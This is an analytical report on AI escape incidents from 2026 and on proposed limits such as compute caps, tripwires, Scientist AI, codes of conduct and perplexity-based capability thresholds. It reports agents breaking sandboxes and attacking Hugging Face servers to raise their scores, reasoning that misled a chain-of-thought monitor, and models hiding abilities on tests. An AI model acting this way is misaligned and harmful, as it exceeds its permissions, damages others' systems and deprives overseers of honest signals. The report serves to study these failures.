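In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, since Claude had written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that judgment. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model's restraint may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. METR has an agreement to investigate all four cases independently.

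Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a new monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads chains of thought after the event. The monitor missed this incident because the reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught it. A monitor that accepts a model's own account of its situation is therefore not fully independent of that model.

| Case | Limit in place | How it failed | Who detected it | Time to containment |
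|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Sandboxes with no internet or contact between agents | Agents got through a service that all the sandboxes shared | Hugging Face; OpenAI's security alert came later | About 12 days |
| OpenAI research model, September | Training environment with filtered network access | Gap in the filter; automatic shutdown also failed | OpenAI's monitoring | Under 3 hours |
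| Claude Opus 4.7 | Instructions saying there was no internet | Connection left open by mistake | Anthropic's review in July | Nobody intervened during the runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Same | The software library removed the package; Anthropic's review found the cause | About an hour for the package |
| Anthropic research model | Same | Same | Anthropic's review in July | The model stopped itself |
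| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Same | Same | Anthropic, in August | Nobody intervened; found about seven months later |

### Would a stronger swarm have been a catastrophe?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, grants that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. But he warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The warning is part of his case for slowing AI development.

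His period runs from March to September 2027, so events have not tested it yet. He assumes that abilities will keep growing at the recent, faster rate and that alignment will not improve much before then. Anthropic's own results cast some doubt on the second assumption. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Even at 30%, a swarm of hundreds would take many such actions.

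A botnet on that scale would be a disaster but not necessarily a breakout. Ordinary hijacked computers cannot run a frontier model, so the agents directing them would still depend on data centers that people could switch off.

Other accounts of the incidents are less alarming. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its assigned objective far beyond what the researchers intended, which is different from having plans of its own. Anthropic likewise found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI points to the agents that refused or objected as evidence that some ethical boundaries held.

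The small damage is weak reassurance, though, because the agents were after a better score and causing damage did not help them get one. Their activity also fell sharply on July 12, partly because many runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended at about the same time, for reasons METR does not know. Hundreds of agents carried on without the ones that refused, so refusal by some copies of a model does not limit the rest.

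### From these agents to a superintelligence

The incidents show that current models will sometimes knowingly go beyond their instructions, and break into other people's computers, to complete a task. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. These incidents support MIRI's premise that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend.

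It is much less clear how often this would happen in ordinary use, because these were hacking tests, often with impossible tasks and with safeguards switched off. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. But rare behavior can still matter, since a single agent's request for help was enough to start the message board in July.

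The incidents do not establish that a superintelligence would escape. The limits that failed had gaps that people could have found and closed, such as an open connection or a monitor that nobody had turned on, so their failure is little evidence of how several well-built, independent limits would hold. The agents also showed little of the self-preservation that MIRI predicts. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, and several crashed their own runs. Most importantly, the last stage of an escape never happened, and the agents stopped when OpenAI's staff ended the runs by hand.

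That success doesn't show that people could stop a superintelligence either, since a far more capable system might prepare for a shutdown before anyone noticed a problem. Today's systems are already hard to oversee. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that the copies had lied.

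## Choosing what to limit

Someone choosing a limit needs to know which stage of an escape it would stop, whether it would also hinder a company or state that means to defect, what benefits people would lose, and how it would fail.

### Bostrom's four methods

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the basic options into motivation selection, which gives a system goals that keep it from wanting to do harm, and capability control, which restricts what the system can do whatever its goals are. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists the book's four kinds of capability control: boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

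Boxing means confining the system, either physically or by restricting the information that goes in and out. It applies at the third stage of an escape, when the system tries to get past a limit. A perfectly sealed box would prevent people from getting nearly all the benefits of a superintelligence, and Bostrom argued that even minimal communication leaves some danger. For example, a system that is only allowed to answer typed questions can still try to persuade the reader to help it.

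An incentive makes the system depend on a reward that people control, so that cooperating is its best option. This works only while the system cannot take the reward for itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that an AI that can seize control of its reward gets the most reward by doing so and then protecting itself. One leading developer has already seen a model try this, without success.

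Stunting means running the system on slower hardware or giving it poorer data. Compute caps are the modern form. Too little stunting leaves the system dangerous and too much makes it useless, and nobody knows how much room there is in between.

A tripwire shuts the system down automatically when it shows signs of danger. It barely interferes with ordinary use, but it acts late, and someone has to guess beforehand which sign will come first. The shutdown also has to work, and it failed to in OpenAI's September incident.

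The developer installs all four and can remove them, so they do little to hinder defection. Bostrom saw capability control as a temporary aid until researchers learned how to give a system the right motives.

### What people now propose to limit

A capability limit keeps a model within the range where people can still judge its work, so it acts at the second stage, before the system has tried anything. It is the most direct of the current proposals, because it restricts the ability that makes a superintelligence dangerous, but it is also the hardest to measure. One suggested yardstick is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text it has not seen, but a model with an unremarkable overall score could still be better than any person at breaking into computers. A capability limit would also leave unsolved any research problems that are beyond weaker models. Testing would miss a defector's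 secret model, because the defector would never submit it.

Compute is easier to count, and developers know roughly how much a training run will need before they start it. A cap on training compute acts at the second stage by holding back the most capable models. A cap on the compute used to run models can help at the fourth stage by leaving an escaped system fewer machines to use. Compute caps are harder to defect from than any other limit discussed here, because outsiders have some chance of finding a large computing site. But they restrict harmless large models along with dangerous ones, and they become less effective as developers learn to do more with the same compute.

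Other proposals would limit how fast AI may help build its successors, for example by requiring a waiting period before a company uses a new model in its research. These limits also act at the second stage, by giving overseers time to catch up. They sacrifice less than a permanent ceiling because they only delay the benefits. But the AI that speeds up capability research also speeds up safety research, so a rule that slows both may leave overseers no better off. Outsiders can also see little of what a company's researchers ask a model to do, and anyone who ignores the rule gains a growing lead.

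Limits on access keep a system away from the internet, its own weights, or equipment such as laboratory robots. They act mainly at the third stage, and they reduce the system's usefulness less than other limits do, because a biologist can still get the AI's advice and run the experiment by hand. They fail when someone overlooks a gap, as happened in the incidents of 2026. They do not hinder defection, because a defector decides what its own system may access.

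Limits can also apply to the kind of system developers build. Bengio and colleagues mention three ways to make an agent safer: restrict its knowledge to one field, restrict the actions it can take, or train it to plan only a short way ahead. For example, a system that knows only protein chemistry is unlikely to rent servers under a false name. These limits make every stage before the last one harder, but developers would have to give up the general-purpose agents that many customers want. A developer could also undo some of the limits quickly and privately by connecting a passive model to software that lets it act.

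### Aguirre's proposal

Aguirre builds a system of regulation on this idea. He argues that the most acute risks come from AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that people could get almost everything they want from "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but it is narrow and passive. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow.

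His definitions are fairly concrete. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long real-world tasks without significant human oversight, or if people could easily make it do so. Strong generality means that it performs many tasks for which nobody specifically trained it. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model must do this across a broad range of tasks. The more of these properties a system has, the more its developer must do:

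| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), depending on its use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk of major harm, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove |
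| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps are 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for training and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for running a system. Developers would have to report any model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. The training total includes fine-tuning and data preparation. For a distilled model, it also includes the compute that went into the larger model it learned from, so a developer could not get under the cap by distilling a model that was over it.

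Tier 3 is in effect, though not formally, a ban until someone can produce the required guarantee. Aguirre thinks nobody can at present.

Aguirre would also use liability, because courts can apply it sooner than a new agency can write detailed rules. Developers of tier 3 systems would have to pay for any harm even if no one proved them at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could avoid this stricter liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the compute the caps allow. This gives companies a reason to build such systems, but liability offers little protection against a breakout, because afterwards there might be no working court in which to sue. Aguirre agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks.

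The caps are looser than they look, since the running cap would allow the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, with its thousands of simultaneous copies. Aguirre says that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low, and he intends the caps as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. The caps would also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. He cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models followed the same trend, regulators would have to lower the training cap about a hundredfold in five years, to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, to hold capability steady. His plan lets an international agency lower the cap, but each reduction would make some existing models illegal, and their owners would oppose it.

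Keeping the three properties apart may be even harder. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that a highly general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Many of today's frontier agents, including those that attacked Hugging Face, probably meet all three definitions already. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 to prevent something he thought was still to come, but the same rules would now require companies to license or withdraw products that people use every day. He himself warned that a system is exceedingly difficult to roll back once people have deployed it.

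Aguirre points out that valuable science can be done far below the caps, since AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer, but argues that waiting is still the better choice because almost everyone can enjoy the benefits later if the technology proves safe, while a mistake could be irreversible. This argument overlooks the tens of millions of people who die every year, some of whom faster medical progress might have saved. How much those deaths should count against waiting depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

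### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with no autonomy, which would explain the world without pursuing any goals in it. Its world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. If a doctor asked whether a new drug would damage the liver, the system would give a probability and the reasons for it, and the doctor or another AI could question each reason.

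Current models learn partly by imitating people and partly by earning rewards, and Bengio and colleagues think both methods can produce deception and self-preservation. They propose a Scientist AI, which would instead be trained to give the correct probability of each answer given the data. This target is fixed, and nothing the system did in the world could change it. They argue that the target has a single best solution, so more compute should bring the system closer to it and make it safer. Experiments suggest that current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as developers train them with more compute.

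A system that only makes predictions can still affect events. If it forecasts that a candidate will win an election, some people may vote differently. A system that learned to choose its forecasts for their effects would have become an agent without anyone intending it. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose that the system answer as though it did not exist, or as though its answers had no effect on the world.

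"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" suggests that scientists could use Scientist AI to design experiments, and that AI researchers could use it to build more capable systems more safely. The system could also serve as a guardrail on agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high.

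People would have to choose that threshold carefully, because small risks add up. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. If agents take ten million actions a day that fall just below the threshold, they could cause almost ten disasters a day. A safe threshold depends on the total number of actions all agents take, which will keep rising.

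A Scientist AI acts as a limit at the first stage, since a system without goals cannot have the wrong ones. People would lose the convenience of having an AI do a job from start to finish, but they would keep much of the scientific benefit. The main weakness is that someone could turn the system into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve some aim and carries out the answer. The design also does nothing to stop defection, and Bengio and colleagues expect that some people may knowingly deploy dangerous agents for profit, out of malice, or because they would like AI to replace humanity. Their paper is a research plan, so its safety claims still need testing on a working system as capable as a frontier agent.

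### Microsoft's draft code

Most leading companies are building agents anyway, and some hope to train them to accept human control. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft released in September 2026, puts human control above capability. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), Microsoft's own models would never resist correction or shutdown, would communicate in ways people can understand, and would treat any violation of the code as a failure. The last rule is meant to address models that go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot".

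Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft's draft code is 37 pages long and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks and plans to use the code in training afterwards.

In Bostrom's terms this is motivation selection, and it acts mainly at the first stage. It could also help at the last stage, because people can still stop a system that does not resist shutdown. A small drawback is that some tasks will go unfinished when the only way to complete them breaks a rule.

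The code will work only if models can be trained to follow it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ignored a similar rule about what would count as failure. Training a rule into a model may work better than stating it in the instructions for one test, but a model could still hide its resistance to shutdown during tests, as it could hide any other aim. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, and Microsoft can rewrite it.

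### Prohibiting superintelligence

People who trust none of these safeguards want to stop attempts to build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once most scientists agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and once the public strongly supports going ahead. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, were among the first to sign.

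The two conditions cover different dangers. Scientists might agree on a safe method that most people still reject because they don't want machines to take their jobs. The public might also be eager for a system that experts consider unsafe. Both conditions put the burden of proof on the people who want to build such systems. Bengio and colleagues defend the same approach with the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extreme and nobody can establish how likely it is.

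The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, how large a majority would be needed, or which countries' publics would have to approve. Researchers might also struggle to reach a consensus about controlling superintelligence without studying systems close to it, and building those systems is part of the danger.

The statement is also about a finished product, while a law would have to prohibit certain training runs before anyone knew what they would produce. Aguirre recommends defining anything prohibited as crisply as possible, and "superintelligence" is not a crisp term. A system that surpassed everyone at hacking, persuasion and AI research but was poor at many other tasks might fall outside the definition and still cause a breakout. A working prohibition would therefore need to include a compute cap or a capability limit, as MIRI's proposed treaty does.

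A ban on superintelligence would prevent an escape if everyone obeyed it, because no superintelligence would exist. It would also give up the most, including whatever a safe superintelligence could have done to advance medicine or reduce poverty. And it would make defection more tempting, because a state that secretly broke the ban would have the world's only superintelligence.

### The containment theorem

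Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their 2021 proof in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose someone had a perfect harm detector. Given any program *R* and any input *D*, this procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* will harm people. Now take any program *T* with an input *I*, and write a new program called HaltHarm that does two things in order:

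1. Run *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world.
2. If *T* ever stops, do something that harms people.

HaltHarm causes harm if *T* stops and causes none if *T* runs forever. Giving HaltHarm to a perfect harm detector would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so the detector would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this, so no perfect harm detector can exist.

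Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act. They add that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, based on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to other questions about what programs compute.

The proof is correct, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. The paper defines a control strategy as one that blocks a machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Switching the machine off permanently would not count as containing it, because that also blocks harmless actions. In practice, a safety rule can be useful even if it blocks some harmless actions. For example, an inspector could approve only the programs that someone has proved safe. The inspector would reject many harmless programs but would never approve a harmful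 one, provided the proofs covered every way of doing harm.

The theorem is also about a single method that works for every program, whereas a developer needs an answer about only one program and can write it to be easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify the busy beavers of every size, but some sizes can be solved individually. In 2016 mathematicians had not settled the case of programs with five internal states, because they could not prove that about 40 of those programs would run forever. An online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

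Some limits avoid the difficulty because they do not depend on predicting behavior. No general method can determine whether any given program will ever stop, but running a program for a trillion steps shows whether it stops within that many. A compute cap works the same way. A meter counts the operations and cuts off the program at the limit, whatever the program was going to do next. Rice's theorem does not apply because it concerns what a program computes, not how long it runs.

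Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as software for scheduling trains. They doubt that this could help with a superintelligence, which would take in the state of the whole world and work on problems like epidemics and poverty. Their doubt is reasonable when applied to proving the AI itself safe, but less persuasive when applied to the much simpler software around it. Aguirre suggests proving that this software has a particular property, such as always letting a person shut the system down, and he expects AI to make longer proofs practical. Such a proof still assumes that the hardware works as described and that no employee agrees to let the AI out.

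### Where each limit leaves a gap

In the table, "aim" marks a stage the limit is meant to stop, and "helps" marks a stage it makes harder. The last column covers defection.

| Limit | Wrong goals | Capability beyond oversight | Getting past a limit | Gaining money, compute and helpers | Shutdown no longer works | Defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | – | Aim | Helps | Helps | Helps | – |
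| Compute cap | – | Aim | – | Helps | Helps | Helps, with inspections |
| Limit on the speed of self-improvement | – | Aim | – | – | – | – |
| Limits on autonomy and generality | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | – | – |
| Limits on access | – | – | Aim | Helps | – | – |
| Tripwires | – | – | Aim | Helps | – | – |
| Scientist AI | Aim | – | Helps, as a guardrail | – | – | – |
| Code of conduct | Aim | Helps | – | – | Helps | – |
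| Prohibition | – | Aim | – | – | – | – |

None of these limits addresses the last stage, so people have to separately prepare a way to shut down large computing sites. Only a compute cap does much to address defection, and only if inspectors can find the chips.

The company in the 2028 scenario relied only on restricting access, and its system got out through a connection that a person had approved. A capability limit alone would have kept the system's work understandable, but a weaker model can still get out through an open connection, as Claude models did in 2026. With a compute cap alone, better algorithms might have produced an equally capable system below the cap. A code of conduct alone would have relied on the same training that had already given the system the wrong goal.

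Adding a second limit does not always make up for the weaknesses of the first. If a developer combines capability tests with a code of conduct, a model that recognizes tests could hide both its abilities and its disobedience. A compute cap and a network barrier make a better pair, especially if outside inspectors count the chips and the company's own staff run the barrier. An AI that persuaded an engineer to open the network would not gain any chips at that site. However, this pair would not measure how capable the model had become.

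## Setting a capability limit and measuring models against it

A capability limit needs a measure of ability, a point on that measure that no model may pass, and a rule for moving the point. OpenAI published the most prominent proposal for such a limit in two posts in November 2026. In the first, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued for perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, set out the broader principle in OpenAI's statement on keeping people in control. They want evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and want developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold.

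Developers would agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until they could monitor AI behavior well enough. "We must establish a stopping point," OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The test for moving past the limit would be a concrete milestone, such as a new generation of tools for monitoring chains of thought, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). Developers would then set a higher limit with a harder milestone, and any developer whose safeguards fell behind would have to wait.

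### How perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages the results over the whole text. This average is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. For a text with *N* tokens to predict, where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on:

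loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*

perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Suppose that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 1/2, then gives "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/8. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (0.693, 1.386 and 2.079), which is 1.386. The perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

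Predicting text can require understanding. Following a proof, for example, makes its last line easier to predict. Pachocki thinks that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that the many techniques developers apply afterwards mostly harness that intelligence.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. It has now published results for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. It measured them on the same set of code from its codebase, which it had kept out of their training. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the abilities from 杨.

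| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Later models | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model | Solutions to a series of long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | None announced | Further transformative abilities, by OpenAI's forecast |

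The conversion to perplexity depends on the base of the logarithm. Raschka assumes the natural logarithm, the usual choice in machine learning. If OpenAI had used base 2 instead, the perplexities for 0.99 and 0.76 would be 1.99 and 1.69. With natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that began solving open problems.

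That looks like a modest gain for such a large change in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki expects the next window to bring abilities that people do not yet have tests for.

The window may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under three months, so companies that want a limit in place before then would have to agree on one very soon.

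Perplexity has the advantage of summarizing a model's broad ability in one number. Developers can check it before they start reinforcement learning, or even during pretraining, when they can still stop the run early. It also stays useful longer than most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on a benchmark called MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

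### Comparing one company with another

Pachocki acknowledges that companies cannot yet compare their scores directly, because each uses different test data. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761. A direct comparison would wrongly suggest that the older and much weaker model is the better predictor, because the two losses come from different codebases and measure different things.

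Even on the same text, a model's score depends on how it divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 60 on a passage. If one divides the passage into 60 tokens and the other into 50, their average losses are 1.0 and 1.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small.

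A neutral body could solve much of this by keeping one secret collection of text and running every company's base models on it. The body would need access to the companies' unreleased models.

It would still be uncertain how much a given drop in loss improves a model's ability. Part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so loss has a floor that no model can get below. Pachocki says nobody knows where the floor is, and that close to it a small drop could mean a large gain in intelligence. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would eliminate half of the avoidable error, but only about a sixth if the floor were 0.30. Lowering the limit in equal steps could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

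### What perplexity misses

Pachocki also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning can greatly improve a model's results without reducing its perplexity. Kaplan makes this his first objection and supports it with a second measure, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an index works. It gives every model one number for capability and every benchmark one number for difficulty, much as chess ratings do for players and puzzles. A model scores near the minimum on benchmarks far above its level and near 100% on those far below it, with an S-shaped curve in between. The researchers fitted the curves to results from about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in difficulty, the index can continue after the easier ones stop being informative.

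The table gives the loss and the index score for several models, from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Losses are comparable only within one company.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
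| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was clearly more capable. The difference in capability came from training after pretraining. The index scores do not compare companies perfectly fairly, since Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models as released to the public, but this does not affect the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5.

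The two measures also diverge in 2026. The loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster, but the improvement in their index scores did not speed up as much. METR's hypothesis, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. Perplexity tests one token at a time, but a model may write thousands before it answers a hard problem.

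Ho and colleagues acknowledge that an index oversimplifies by reducing capability to a single number, that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and that few benchmarks capture how messy real work is. An index also covers only finished models, so a dangerous ability may already exist before anyone measures it.

### Gaming, and a push toward riskier training

Developers usually try to make their models look better on tests, but a ceiling would give them a reason to do the opposite. Kaplan argues that this would cost them almost nothing with perplexity, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. For example, developers normally make progressively smaller adjustments to the weights toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could change that schedule, report a higher loss, and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. They could also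 add other training goals, or leave the test data in a format the model is not used to. None of these methods requires lying. Lowering a model's score on a capability index is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or cheat in a way that an auditor is more likely to catch.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies to build smaller base models and train them with far more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores, which is what the agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing.

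As evidence, Kaplan compares four recent Claude models that went through similar later training. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behavior, where lower is better. The score fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is thin evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. It covers only four models, all from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so some of its good behavior may have been a response to the audit.

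Another argument for worrying more about pretraining is that it may make models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. Kaplan grants this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater. Limiting both the base model and the finished model would make the question less urgent, because a company could not get past the limit by switching from one kind of training to the other.

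### No number and no enforcer

Neither OpenAI post gives a number for the first limit. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but no point on the perplexity scale marks human ability, so somebody would still have to decide what perplexity is too far beyond it. The education technology writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's statement a fancy way of admitting that there are no limits.

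The Rupture Brief points out that Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier or government overseer, and that each company would score itself on its own private code. A company about to cross the limit would itself decide whether it had crossed it and whether its safeguards were ready. Altman has said that companies already agreed, in the White House Accords, to establish safety standards, and that perplexity could help them do so. The accords could offer a way to adopt the idea, but an agreement to write standards doesn't restrain anyone until the standards exist.

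Downes' criticism is a little too harsh. A movable limit can still restrain a company if it moves only after the company meets a condition it could fail to meet. Whether the limit in OpenAI's proposal would do so depends on a milestone that nobody has yet defined.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Companies already use another kind of capability threshold, based on specific abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's safety policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI applied this policy to a model released in March. The company treated the model as having "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry, which required extra safeguards for each. It found no plausible chance that the model had reached "High" for self-improvement.

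These tests are closer to what someone preventing an escape needs to know. They measure abilities a model could use at different stages of an escape, such as getting out of a sandbox, copying itself to another machine or earning money online. Perplexity doesn't measure any of these directly. However, testers can look only for abilities they have thought of, and they usually do so after the model has been trained. Perplexity might at least indicate that a new ability is likely.

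A low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better instructions, more training, longer attempts or different software around the model could bring out more ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

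### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly on it and so score below a threshold. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of testing and training, and existing audits to become less reliable as a result.

A model that breaks out of a test sandbox has shown that it can, whatever it believed about its situation. High scores for dangerous abilities are therefore still good evidence that a model has them, while low scores become weaker evidence that it doesn't. Good behavior is the least reliable result because, as MIRI warns, the model may be waiting for a better opportunity.

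Testers have some ways to find a hidden ability. They can briefly train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, or compare its test results with the quality of its everyday work. They can also use the base model's loss to forecast how the finished model should perform, and investigate if it does much worse. A sufficiently capable model might defeat all these checks, but only by hiding the same ability consistently in several settings. Testers have no equally good way to find hidden intentions, so it is safer to base a limit on what a model can do and assume it might use any ability it has.

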